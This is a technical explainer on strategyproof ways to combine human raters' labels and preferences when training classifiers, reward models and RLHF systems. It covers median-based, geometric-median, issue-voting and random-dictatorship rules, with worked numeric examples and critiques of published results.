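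No other lottery can fix this. In Huang and colleagues' example, there are $d+1$ raters, and the features force the model's predictions for them to add up to zero. If the true scores add up to $t$, the gaps between scores and predictions also add up to $t$, whichever model the developer picks. Least squares makes these gaps equal, so the total squared error is $t^2/(d+1)$.

Now imagine the total of the scores rising from zero to $t$. At zero, a perfect fit exists, and any rule with a finite ratio has to choose it. After that, honesty fixes how fast a rater's expected squared error grows as their true score rises, at twice their average gap. The average gaps add up to the current total, $s$, so the overall squared error reaches

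$$\int_0^t 2s\,ds = t^2,$$

which is $d+1$ times the optimum. Randomising can change who bears the gap, but not this sum. (The full proof averages over many sets of scores, because each rater's calculation varies only their own score.)

For every other positive power of the error, some honest lottery beats $d+1$. But a developer is unlikely to know which power describes the raters, and choosing a lottery for the wrong one could give raters a reason to lie. The leverage rule avoids this problem because it only requires that raters prefer predictions closer to their own scores. A developer who trains one expensive model also gets only one draw from the lottery, which may be much worse than the average.

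### Yes/no labels on shared items

*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) describes a company that wants to filter its all-staff emails and asks its managers to label the last 1,000 as work or spam. The head of research thinks that 90% of the sales team's messages are worthless, but labels all of the team's messages as spam so that the filter catches the worthless ones. The head of sales does the opposite.

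If the filter could treat every email separately, a majority vote on each one would keep the managers honest and make the fewest errors. But a trained filter has limited flexibility, so a label on one email affects how it classifies others. Meir and colleagues assume each rater wants the model to agree with as many of their own labels as possible. They score a rule by dividing the total number of disagreements between its model and the raters' labels by the smallest total any available model could achieve.

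In the simplest case there are only two possible models, one that says yes to everything and one that says no. One rule that makes honesty safe counts each rater's full weight for whichever answer most of their labels favour. At worst, this rule makes three times as many errors as the better model. Suppose one rater labels 51 items yes and 50 no, and another labels the same 101 items no. Saying no to everything makes 51 errors. Under the rule the two raters tie, and if ties go to yes, it makes 151 errors.

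No deterministic strategyproof rule can do better than 3 in general. Suppose one rater labels everything yes and the other labels everything no. If the rule chooses yes, it must also choose yes when the first rater has only 51 yes labels, because otherwise that rater could get a yes by claiming to have 101. If it chooses no, the same problem arises with the raters' roles reversed.

Choosing the answer at random lowers the ratio to 2 if the odds are set correctly. The developer adds up the weight of the raters who favour each answer, then draws an answer with odds proportional to the squares of the two totals. With the two raters above, each answer has an even chance, and the expected number of errors is 101, or 1.98 times the minimum. Drawing one rater at random and using the answer that rater favours is worse when one side has many more supporters. If nine raters label everything no and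 a tenth has 51 yes labels out of 101, drawing a rater makes 2.78 times the minimum number of errors on average, and squaring the totals reduces this to 1.22.

Most training methods choose from far more than two models. Drawing a rater at random and training on that rater's labels alone still works surprisingly well, as long as everyone has labelled the same items. Suppose the best model for the group disagrees with rater $i$ on $e_i$ items, and with all $n$ raters on $E$ labels in total. If the developer draws rater $i$, the model that fits their labels best disagrees with them on at most $e_i$ items. It therefore differs from the group's best model on at most $2e_i$ items, and disagrees with any other rater $j$ on at most $2e_i + e_j$. Adding this up over all raters gives at most

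$$E + 2(n-1)e_i.$$

Averaged over the draw, that is $(3 - 2/n)E$. The ratio is at most 2.8 for ten raters and never reaches 3.

Meir, Almagor and colleagues (2011) proved the matching lower bound in *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification*, so no strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio for every set of models. If each rater's labels fit some available model perfectly, the ratio falls to $2 - 2/n$.

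Strategyproof rules that don't use randomness do much worse. Always training on the same rater gives a ratio of up to $2n-1$ with $n$ raters, because that rater might account for nearly all the disagreement with the best model. For some sets of models, every such rule has a ratio that grows in proportion to $n$. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

A factor of nearly 3 is useful only if raters mostly agree. With ten raters, if the best model contradicts 5% of the labels, the model chosen by drawing a rater contradicts at most 14% on average. If the best model contradicts 30%, that limit rises to 84%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin for every item.

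When raters also label only a sample of the items that the model will label, no useful rule is perfectly strategyproof. Suppose a single rater would label most items no but happens to receive a sample of items that deserve yes. Honest labels would produce a model that labels everything yes, so the rater does better by lying. Larger samples make such accidents rare. When the choice is between two possible models, Meir and colleagues show that $\frac{50}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{10n}{\epsilon}$ labels from each of $n$ raters are enough to keep the expected error rate at most $\epsilon$ above twice the minimum, if raters lie only when they can gain by it. With ten raters and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, that is about 34,500 labels each, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

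### Outside advice and colluding raters

A developer often has a rough idea of the right model before collecting labels, perhaps from last year's data. In *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, Balkanski and Zhu (2024) studied whether such advice can improve the accuracy of rules that make honesty safe, without making those rules perform badly when the advice is wrong.

Advice about the best number can help when the raters are setting a single number. The developer applies project-and-fit, but first adds copies of the advised number, which act much like phantoms when the median is taken. Adding 0.6 copies for each real label keeps the total absolute error within 1.5 times the minimum if the advice is right, and within 9 times if it is wrong. More generally, the developer can choose any $\gamma$ above 0 and up to 2, which makes these limits $1+\gamma$ and $1+4/\gamma$ times the minimum. For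 large numbers of raters, no deterministic strategyproof rule offers a noticeably better trade-off.

Advice is much less useful for yes/no labels on shared items when there are three or more possible models. If a strategyproof lottery guarantees a ratio better than the usual 3 with good advice, its ratio with bad advice can be proportional to the number of raters. If a deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio that grows more slowly than the number of raters with good advice, its ratio with bad advice is unbounded.

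Yes/no labels are also more vulnerable to collusion than scores. Suppose a filter must flag exactly one of three messages, and the developer draws a rater who would be equally happy to flag A or B. If the tie-breaking rule favours A but the rater's friend wants B flagged, the rater can help the friend without losing anything by claiming to object only to B.

Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024) proved, in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, that any rule immune to such favours must sometimes overrule a choice on which all the raters agree. A perfect model is available in that case, so the rule's ratio is infinite. The result applies when the model must label a fixed number of items "yes", at least two fewer than the total, as when a school has a set number of places.

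The result depends on letting raters say yes to as many items as they like. If each rater had to pick exactly as many items as the model will, a drawn rater would always have a single favourite outcome and could not help another rater without ending up worse off. Ruling out every favour that leaves the giver no worse off is also a very strict standard, and a developer might reasonably settle for a rule under which no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members.

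### From a linear layer to a neural network

A reward model is usually a language model with a final linear layer that turns its internal features into a score. If the developer trains only that layer, the results for linear regression apply to raters who each give one numerical score, because the features are public and fixed and the average of two linear layers is also a linear layer.

However, the leverage rule's guarantee is weak at this scale, with a worst-case ratio of 4,097 for a layer with 4,096 coefficients. The lottery would guarantee a ratio just under 2, but it would have to fit 2,048 raters' scores exactly, and the guarantee would hold only if raters care about absolute error.

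The regression results don't cover training a whole neural network. Averaging the predictions of two networks generally gives a result that no single network of the same size would produce, so the set of available models isn't convex. A small change in one rater's score could then shift the best fit to a very different network, and a rater might benefit from causing such a shift with a false score. Huang and colleagues leave deep learning as an open problem. For yes/no labels, drawing a rater at random works in principle for any set of models, including neural networks. But the developer would have to find the network that best fits the drawn rater's labels, and ordinary training only approximates this.

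Freezing the features doesn't help if raters care about more than the item they scored. The animal lover who scores one page for "Jaguar" may want better results for every animal search. An honest score gets the best available prediction for that page, but a false score could shift the shared coefficients and improve the other searches by more than it worsens that page's prediction.

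## Can a median of raters' reward models protect language-model training?

In RLHF, raters choose between pairs of responses and care about how the whole trained model behaves, so the rules for scores and yes/no labels don't carry over directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for this case, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. The developer fits a separate reward model to each rater's choices, then combines the reward models by taking medians instead of adding them up. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits a rater's choices.)

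As in the example with brevity and warmth, a rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its $d$ known features.

### The method step by step

There are $k$ raters, and each answers $n$ comparisons. The developer first uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a list of weights, $\hat\theta_i$, to rater $i$'s choices. With limited data this estimate will be a little off, so the developer draws a region $C_i$ around it that very probably contains the weights the rater was answering by. The region is narrow for features that often differed within the rater's pairs and wide for features that rarely did. Its width shrinks in proportion to

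$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error.

Next, the developer picks one list of weights from each rater's region and takes the median feature by feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of possible medians, $\mathscr{C}$. The developer then scores each available model $\pi$ by the least favourable of these medians:

$$\underline{W}(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\mathscr{C}}\; \theta\cdot z_\pi.$$

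Here $z_\pi$ lists the average level of each feature in the model's responses. The developer trains the model that maximizes this worst-case score.

Suppose warmth is the only feature, on a scale from −1 to 1, and three raters' regions run from −1.1 to −0.9, from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1.2. The median then lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so it must be positive, and the developer makes the model as warm as possible. If the middle region instead ran from −0.2 to 0.4, the median could be positive or negative. The developer would then set warmth to 0, because any other level would score below zero under one of the possible medians.

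### Why each feature has to move separately

The honesty guarantee depends on the assumption that the possible combinations of average feature levels across available models form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature. For example, the developer must be able to set warmth anywhere in its range, however brief the model's responses are.

When the possible models form a box, the best model for any list of weights maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one, regardless of the weights' sizes. If the developer knew all the weights exactly, the method would therefore amount to a majority vote on each feature, at least with an odd number of raters.

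This makes it easy to prove that raters gain nothing by lying. A rater who wants more warmth already has what they want if the median weight on warmth is positive. If the median is negative, most raters reported negative weights, and this rater's report can't change that. Claiming to dislike warmth can only hurt the rater, and exaggerating how much they like it has no effect.

Without the box, the size of a weight matters again. Suppose the model can produce only the two outputs from the earlier example, a with features $(1/2, 1/2)$ and b with features $(3/4, 0)$. The first feature is brevity. Three raters have weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 0.6)$ and $(2, 2)$.

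| | Honest reports | First rater reports (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Median weights | (1, 0.6) | (2, 0.6) |
| Score of a | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Score of b | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Developer's choice | a | b |
| First rater's true reward | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The other two raters both prefer a, but the first rater gets b by doubling a weight in their report. If the developer could have set brevity and warmth separately, the model would have had the maximum of both whether or not the first rater misreported.

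The box is also why the method can avoid the result that ensuring honesty may reduce welfare to $1/k$ of the best possible. The proof of that result gave every output its own feature. A model that produces one output more often must produce others less often, so the feature levels in that proof can't vary independently.

Real responses often involve the same kind of trade-off. For example, a model can't make an answer as short as possible while including as many facts as possible. A reward model computes its score from a language model's internal features, which number in the thousands and overlap heavily, so there is little reason to expect their possible values to form a box either.

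Kleine Buening and colleagues also leave out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, a rater can benefit from exaggerating even in a box. Suppose three raters give warmth weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the starting model is equally likely to be warm (1) or cold (−1). As before, $\beta$ is 10 (a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty), so training multiplies the odds of warm over cold by $e^{10 \times 2w}$, where $w$ is the median weight. The median weight of 0.03 gives an average warmth of 0.29. If the middle rater answers as if their weight were 0.1, the average rises to 0.76, which that rater prefers because they want as much warmth as possible.

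### How estimation weakens the guarantee

Even in a box and without the penalty, the method is exactly strategyproof for a rater only if that rater can report their weights directly, so the developer doesn't have to estimate them from their choices. Estimating the other raters' weights doesn't affect this.

Suppose one rater's true weight on warmth is 0.1, and the other two have weights of 1 and −1, so the first rater's weight is the median. If the developer estimates it as 0.1 with a margin of 0.3, the region runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The developer sets warmth to 0, and the first rater gets a reward of 0. If the first rater instead answers like someone with a weight of 1, the region moves to between 0.7 and 1.3. The developer then makes the model fully warm, which gives the first rater a reward of 0.1.

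Only raters with weak preferences can gain in this way. If the margin is 0.3, the estimate may be off by 0.3 and the region extends another 0.3 beyond it, so an honest rater's region can reach zero only if their true weight is within 0.6 of zero. The rater therefore can't gain more than 0.6. More labels shrink the margin, and the possible gain shrinks with it. The general bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

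$$\text{gain from lying} \;\le\; c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Ignoring the logarithm, the gain is of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many labels halve it.

The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how badly rater $i$'s comparisons cover the things a model could do. If warmth is the only feature and the two responses in every pair differ by 1 in warmth, $\kappa_i$ is 1. If only one pair in a hundred differs this way, $\kappa_i$ is 10, and the rater has to compare a hundred times as many pairs for the same protection. Raters can't raise $\kappa_i$ by lying, because it depends on which pairs they see, not on their answers.

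The comparisons have to cover everything any model might do to guarantee honesty, because the other raters' reports could lead the developer to choose almost any model. Covering the best model's behaviour would be enough for a guarantee about welfare alone.

Because of the cautious step, adding the same amount to the warmth of every response can change the developer's choice, even though it changes no comparison. If the warmth scale ran from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, a developer who was unsure of the median's sign would still choose 0, which would now be the coldest possible model. The rater with a weight of 0.1 could then gain twice as much by exaggerating.

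"Honest" also has an unusual meaning here. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters with mild preferences will often pick the response they like less, so a mild rater who thinks carefully and always picks the response they prefer looks the same as one who exaggerates. Kleine Buening and colleagues define lying as answering by false weights throughout. They don't let raters change individual answers afterwards, since those changes could only be correcting noise.

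They argue that exaggeration does no harm. A rater who exaggerates without changing the sign of any weight only makes it easier for the developer to see which way the rater leans. The method's welfare guarantee is the same whether raters are honest or follow any strategy that is never worse for them than the alternatives.

### How many raters and labels it takes

That guarantee limits how far average welfare can fall below the best possible:

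$$\text{welfare loss} \;\le\; c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how badly the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour, for the rater whose comparisons cover it worst. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second comes from estimating the weights from limited data. Without constants, logarithms and $\kappa^*$, the bound is $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$.

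| Features | Raters | First term | Labels per rater to bring the second term down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.63 | 625,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1 billion |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 2.02 | 410 billion |

No developer will collect a billion labels from each rater. Adding raters improves the first term but worsens the second unless every rater also answers more questions.

The factor of $k$ in the second term may come from the proof rather than the method. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive it by replacing the raters' true weights with the estimates one at a time and adding up the resulting changes in the median. But if every estimate is within 0.1 of the true weight, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the true median, however many raters there are. With a single feature, this argument removes the factor.

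The constant $c$ also grows quickly with the range of possible rewards. It contains a factor of about 5 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, about 150 if they lie between −5 and 5, and about 22,000 if they lie between −10 and 10. The factor grows because a rater with a strong preference nearly always picks the same response, so each further choice reveals very little about how strong the preference is.

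In this setting, no RLHF method can guarantee a loss smaller than order $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with honest raters. If all raters have the same weights, the median equals the mean, so the first term disappears.

### When the median and the mean disagree

The method does not always converge to the best possible model as the numbers of raters and labels grow, although Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that it does. The best model for average welfare depends on the means of the raters' weights, but the method uses the medians, and the gap between them need not shrink as more raters are added.

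Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of +0.1 and 40% give it a weight of −1. The median is +0.1 and the mean is −0.34. If the developer follows the median and can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1, they set it to 1, which gives raters an average reward of −0.34. Setting it to −1 would have given +0.34, and leaving it at 0 would have given 0. The loss from following the median is therefore 0.68, and it stays the same however many raters are sampled in these proportions, whereas $\sqrt{d/k}$ falls to 0.01 with one feature and 10,000 raters.

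The error is in a lemma stating that the median of a large sample lies close to the mean for any population whose weights rarely stray far from their average. The proof counts the raters whose weight exceeds the mean by at least some amount $t$, and it works only if these raters are likely to be fewer than half. In the example, 60% of raters have a weight 0.44 above the mean.

The result would hold under the extra assumption that each feature's weights follow a bell curve, which has its mean and median at the same point. Symmetry alone would not be enough. If half of a population has a weight of 1.5 and the other half −0.5, the weights are symmetric around a mean of 0.5, but chance determines which group has the majority in a random sample.

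Kleine Buening and colleagues repeat the convergence claim in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, where coverage is the only condition they name. Their March 2025 preprint has no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how lopsided real raters' weights are. But lopsided preferences are easy to imagine. In the Pell Grant example, a majority would slightly rather not read about the grant while a minority badly need to know about it, and the median reflects the majority's preference.

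Another of Moulin's rules might work better than the median. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (2016) examines how well strategyproof rules can estimate a population's mean when each person wants the estimate to be close to their own value. Some of these rules have a smaller mean squared error than the median when the population is symmetric. Others have a smaller worst-case error than the median for lopsided populations, as long as all values lie within a known range.

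But in a box only the sign of the combined weight matters, and under any of Moulin's rules that sign depends only on how many raters report a positive weight. A developer could require two-thirds of raters to want more of a feature before providing it. This threshold would give the right answer in the 60/40 example, but the wrong one if 60% of raters had a weight of +1 and 40% had −0.1, because the mean weight would be +0.56.

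The guarantee covers only one liar at a time, so groups of raters can also gain by lying together. Suppose there are three raters and three features. Each rater gives a different feature a weight of 3 and the other two a weight of −1. Each feature then has two raters against it, so the developer sets all three to −1, and each rater gets $-3+1+1=-1$. If the raters all claim to like every feature, the developer sets all three to 1, which gives the best possible model, and each rater gets $3-1-1=1$.

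The median also fails to keep raters honest if each rater wants their own report to be the one adopted. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), Hao and Duan analyse a system in which raters report how strongly they prefer one response to another, and the system adopts the median report for each prompt. In their model, an honest report from a rater with unusual views has no chance of being adopted, so the rater moves it towards the middle. In equilibrium all the reports converge on one point, and the system's average loss doesn't shrink to zero however many rounds it runs.

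### One point and equal pulls

Taking medians feature by feature can produce a result that no rater wants. Suppose three raters are dividing a training budget between coding, writing and mathematics, and each wants to spend all of it on a different subject. Their reports are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The median for each subject is 0, so no subject gets any money.

The geometric median avoids this by treating each report as a single point. It is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports. In the budget example, it gives each subject a third. It is always some weighted average of the reports, and with one feature it is the ordinary median.

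*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes the geometric median as a tug-of-war. Every rater pulls the result towards their own report with the same force, however far away that report is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel out. Under the mean, a rater's pull grows with the distance between their report and the result.

As a result, a minority of liars can move the median only a limited distance. Suppose 60 honest raters all have ideals within a distance $r$ of some central point, and 40 liars coordinate their reports. If the median moved far from the centre, the honest raters would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, and the 40 liars couldn't pull hard enough to balance them. Balancing the forces shows that the median stays within $1.34r$ of the centre. With 51 honest raters and 49 liars, the limit rises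 to $3.6r$.

A rater can still gain by changing the direction of their pull. For example, suppose three raters disagree about two features, detail and warmth. The first wants $(0, 2)$, the second wants $(0, 0)$, and the third wants a huge amount of detail and no warmth. Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. The third rater always pulls straight towards more detail, so the result must lie on a fixed line that starts at $(0, 0)$ and rises at 60 degrees. The first rater's report determines how far along that line the result is.

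| First rater's report | Result | Distance from the first rater's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), honest | (0.58, 1) | 1.15 |
| (0, 3) | (0.87, 1.5) | 1 |

The first rater overstates their taste for warmth, which moves the result to the point on the line closest to their ideal. When they reported honestly, the result was 1.15 times as far from that ideal.

Taking the median of each feature separately would have given this rater no reason to misreport. For two features, Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that rules of this kind are the only strategyproof ones that treat raters alike and whose results never jump when a report changes slightly. However, a group of raters can still gain by misreporting together. In the budget example, honest reports leave each rater at a distance of 1 from their ideal, but if all three agree to report a third for each subject, the distance falls to 0.82.

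The result for the geometric median assumes that raters want the outcome to be as close as possible to an ideal point. This assumption suits adjustable qualities, such as how cautious and how warm a model should be. It suits reward weights less well, because in a box, doubling a rater's weights doesn't change which model they want. With one feature, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median, so it also gets the 60/40 example wrong.

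### Why polarisation rewards lying

Theorists could accept a rule under which lying never brings the result more than, say, 1.2 times closer to the rater's ideal. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the geometric median has no such limit. The gain can be arbitrarily large, depending on how the other raters' ideals are spread.

Suppose 1,000 other raters are all at a distance of 1 from a central point. 900 of them disagree only about politics, half on each side, and the other 100 disagree only about warmth, also half on each side. If the result moves slightly towards one political side, the 900 still pull equally in both directions, so only the 100 pull it back. If it moves slightly towards more warmth, the 900 pull it back. One extra rater can therefore move the result by up to about 0.01 on politics but only about 0.001 on warmth.

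An honest rater pulls straight towards their ideal. But each rater has only one unit of force to divide between the features, and it moves the result nine times as far on politics. A rater who cares equally about both features can do better by overstating their political views and understating their views on warmth. If $\Lambda$ is the ratio between how strongly the result resists movement in its most and least resistant directions, then with two features the honest result can be up to

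$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}}$$

times as far from the rater's ideal as the best result they could get by lying. In the example $\Lambda$ is 9 and the factor is 1.67. If 990 of the 1,000 disagreed only about politics, it would be about 5.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in a large population the gain is very unlikely to exceed this kind of limit by more than a small amount. With more than two features, the limit is at least the value of the formula and at most $\Lambda$. The theorem covers smooth populations with at least five features, where randomly drawn ideals are usually far apart, so a report rarely falls right next to the result and complicates the calculation.

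No single rater in the example can shift the result by more than about 0.02 in total, so lying could bring the result 1.67 times closer to a rater's ideal only if that ideal is already within about 0.05 of the result. For an ideal at a distance of 1, lying could bring the result at most about 2% closer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues likewise note that lying brings a large gain only if a rater's ideal is in a very precise place, and that such strong incentives are unlikely in practice.

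They also ran a simulation with 500,000 ideals drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve and 5,000 strategic raters who all wanted the same thing. The more they stretched the bell curve in one direction, the more the strategic raters gained. The simulation used an ideal chosen to be easy to exploit, so it doesn't show what a typical group would gain.

A more serious worry is that all the raters might lie. Each rater does best by exaggerating on the most divisive feature and playing down the rest. If they all do this, their reports look more polarised than they are, which gives each rater more reason to exaggerate on that feature. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that this cycle could lead raters to ignore everything except the most polarised question. They infer this from one rater's best response and don't calculate where the cycle would end.

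### Stretching the divisive feature

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose the skewed geometric median as a remedy. The developer rescales some features, finds the geometric median on the new scales, and converts the result back. With the right scales, the result is equally hard to move in every direction, and the incentive to lie disappears as the population grows.

In the example with politics and warmth, the developer would have to stretch the politics scale by a factor of about 2.08, the cube root of 9, to make the resistance to movement equal on both. The stretch makes movement on politics count for more, which strengthens the resistance to it. It also moves the 900 political raters further away, so their pulls change direction less when the result moves on warmth, which weakens the resistance to that movement.

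If raters care more about politics than about warmth, so that each unit of distance on politics matters $Y$ times as much to them, then resistance on politics has to be $Y^2$ times the resistance on warmth instead of equal to it. Under the unstretched rule, incentives are worst when raters disagree most about the feature they care about most, which is probably common.

No single stretch can suit raters who care about the features to different degrees. There is also no proof that the right stretch always exists, and no general method for finding it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that stretching the scales generally moves the result, so a developer can't just measure the resistance at the old result and correct for it. The developer would also have to work from the raters' reports, which may already exaggerate how much the raters disagree.

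## Can a model settle each question by a vote or by a randomly drawn rater?

Taking the median of raters' reward weights keeps raters honest only if the model can set each feature separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues remove that restriction by looking at what the finished model does for each rater. They assume a system that must answer many two-way questions, such as which of two patients should get a kidney or which of two responses to show a user. The developer of such a system can safely hold a vote on every question or let a randomly drawn rater answer it.

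### What a model delivers

Suppose half of a chatbot's requests are greetings and half ask for instructions, and it can answer each request briefly or warmly. Each answer has two features, brevity and warmth. For a greeting, the brief answer scores 1 higher on brevity and 2 lower on warmth than the warm answer, so the difference between them is $(1,-2)$. For instructions, the difference is $(2,-1)$.

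Let $\alpha_z$ be this difference for question $z$, and $p_z$ the chance that the model gives the brief answer. The model's impact is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(p_z - \tfrac12\right)\alpha_z\right],$$

averaged over the questions the model will face. It measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss between the answers would. A chatbot that is always warm in greetings and always brief in instructions has an impact of $(0.25, 0.25)$, a quarter of a unit more brevity and warmth per request.

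A rater with feature weights $\theta_n$ gains $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n$ when the model gives the brief answer instead of the warm one. Averaging over questions gives the rater's welfare, measured from the coin toss:

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n\right] = \theta_n\cdot\psi.$$

So two models with the same impact are equally good for every rater, even if they answer individual questions differently. Welfare is also linear in the impact, although it isn't linear in the model's weights. The possible impacts always form a convex shape, but not always a box. In this example they form a slanted parallelogram, because the chatbot can't be as brief as possible and as warm as possible at once.

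### A vote on each question

Three raters care about brevity and warmth to different degrees. The table shows how much more each rater gains from a brief answer than from a warm one.

| Rater and weights | Greetings | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, (1, 0) | +1 | +2 |
| Rater 2, (0, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| Rater 3, (2, 2) | −2 | +2 |
| Total | −3 | +3 |
| Majority | Warm, 2–1 | Brief, 2–1 |

If the developer adds up the reported gains, honest reports lead to warm greetings and brief instructions. Rater 1 can do better by reporting weights of $(5, 0)$, which changes the total for greetings from −3 to +1 and makes the chatbot brief throughout. Rater 1's welfare rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.25 to −0.75.

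The same exaggeration has no effect under a majority vote on each question, because weights of $(5, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ produce the same two votes. Rater 1 could change a vote only by claiming to prefer the answer they like less. No combination of false votes can help either, because honest weights give the rater's best vote on every question and the rater's total welfare is the sum of their welfare on each question.

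Wojtowicz and colleagues call this voting by issues. Each question can have its own voting rule, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to win and an answer that every rater chooses always wins. A developer could use a majority vote for matters of tone and let a single objection block a response on a safety question.

The median works the same way. If three raters want 2, 5 and 8, they could vote on whether the result should be higher than each number. A majority says yes for every number below 5 and no for every number above it. Nehring and Puppe proved in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* that, for a broad family of preferences that generalises single-peakedness, every strategyproof rule under which any result can win has this structure.

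Separate votes can contradict each other. Suppose three raters have different favourites among A, B and C, and the developer asks them to vote on whether to reject each option. Each rater rejects the two options that aren't their favourite, so every option loses by two votes to one and none is left to choose. Voting on each question separately therefore works only if the winning answers can be combined.

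A system could meet this requirement by looking up the winning answer to every question, but a single reward model might not be able to. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. A fixed model can still match the vote's effect on welfare if the three questions are equally common, because tossing a coin every time is as good for every rater as following the majorities. For example, a rater who values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 gains 0.5 over a coin toss from each of the first two results and loses 1 from the third. These sum to zero, as they would for any other values.

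### What a rater can choose from

A rater's menu is the set of results they can bring about by changing their own report. The proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem relied on the fact that a strategyproof rule always gives an honest rater their favourite result from their menu. The reverse is also true, because if a rule always gives honest raters their favourite, no lie can get them anything better.

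*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) attributes this 1979 result to Peter Hammond. In its example of a yes-or-no vote, a voter's menu contains both answers if the other votes are tied. Otherwise, it contains only the answer that will win anyway.

In the chatbot example, raters 2 and 3 both vote for warm greetings but disagree about instructions. Rater 1's menu under majority voting therefore contains two models, one that is warm throughout and one that is warm in greetings and brief in instructions. Rater 1 prefers the second and gets it by voting honestly. When the developer added up the gains instead, the menu also contained the model that is brief throughout, which was rater 1's favourite but which rater 1 could get only by misreporting.

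*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) proposes using menus to explain rules for assigning applicants to institutions. In such an explanation, the rule uses everyone else's reports to determine an applicant's menu, then gives the applicant their favourite institution from it. Raters might find a menu explanation more convincing than a formula. In the Valencia experiment, students misreported even under a rule that gave them no reason to.

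The menu test doesn't show how to construct new rules. The single model the developer trains has to be every rater's favourite from their own menu, and the menus change whenever anyone's report does. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has explicitly described all the strategyproof rules that use chance, even for a short list of options, so they study voting by issues and one special case, random dictatorship.

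### Building the lottery into one model

If the developer draws one of the three raters at random and deploys that rater's ideal chatbot, the chance of a brief answer is one in three for greetings and two in three for instructions. A single fixed model can reproduce these probabilities. With weights of $(0.69, 0.69)$, it scores the brief answer 0.69 points below the warm one for greetings and 0.69 points above it for instructions. If it chooses answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, it gives the brief one 33% of the time for greetings and 67% of the time for instructions.

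Every rater gets the same expected welfare from this model as from the lottery. The lottery would give all users a model that follows one rater's tastes for as long as the developer kept it, while the fixed model in effect makes a new draw for every request.

A fixed model can match the lottery's average impact exactly if that impact lies strictly inside the shape formed by all possible impacts. If it lies on the edge, a fixed model can only come close. For example, if all three raters wanted brief instructions, the model would have to give them every time to match the lottery. It can't, because its probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula, and they approach certainty as the weights grow but never reach it.

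The lottery is a poor choice for these three raters because its impact is $(0.083, 0.083)$, which gives each of them only a third of the welfare they would get from majority voting. The lottery does better in the Pell Grant example, where its expected total is −0.5, compared with −1 for a majority vote, which would always leave the grant out. Neither rule gives raters a reason to misreport, so a developer can choose between them based on whether minorities tend to have more at stake than majorities.

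### Pooled training as a random rater

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooling everyone's comparisons, as standard RLHF does, can be equivalent to a lottery over raters. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on question $z$ that favour the brief answer. Fitting stops when the model's choices contain, on average, as much of each feature as the raters' choices do. If the model then answers the same mix of questions it was trained on, choosing with the fitted probabilities, its impact is

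$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\mu_z-\tfrac12\right)\alpha_z\right].$$

Ordinary pooled training can produce a random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater would pick, even if the developer didn't intend it. If the three raters always choose the answer they prefer and each supply a third of the labels on every question, then $\mu_z$ is 1/3 for greetings and 2/3 for instructions. Fitting gives weights of $(0.69, 0.69)$, the same model that reproduced the lottery.

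Pooled RLHF is therefore strategyproof in this setting if raters' choices are deterministic, meaning that honest raters always pick the answer they prefer. A false label then only moves the model towards an answer the rater likes less. This holds even if raters supply different shares of the labels on different questions, as long as their answers don't affect those shares. But a rater who can choose how many comparisons to submit can gain influence by submitting more, even if every label is honest.

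If raters' choices are partly random, a rater can again gain by exaggerating. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rater 1 would honestly pick the brief answer for 73% of greetings and 88% of instructions. Always picking it would raise rater 1's welfare by about 0.085, whatever the others do, because how often raters pick each answer determines how often the model gives it.

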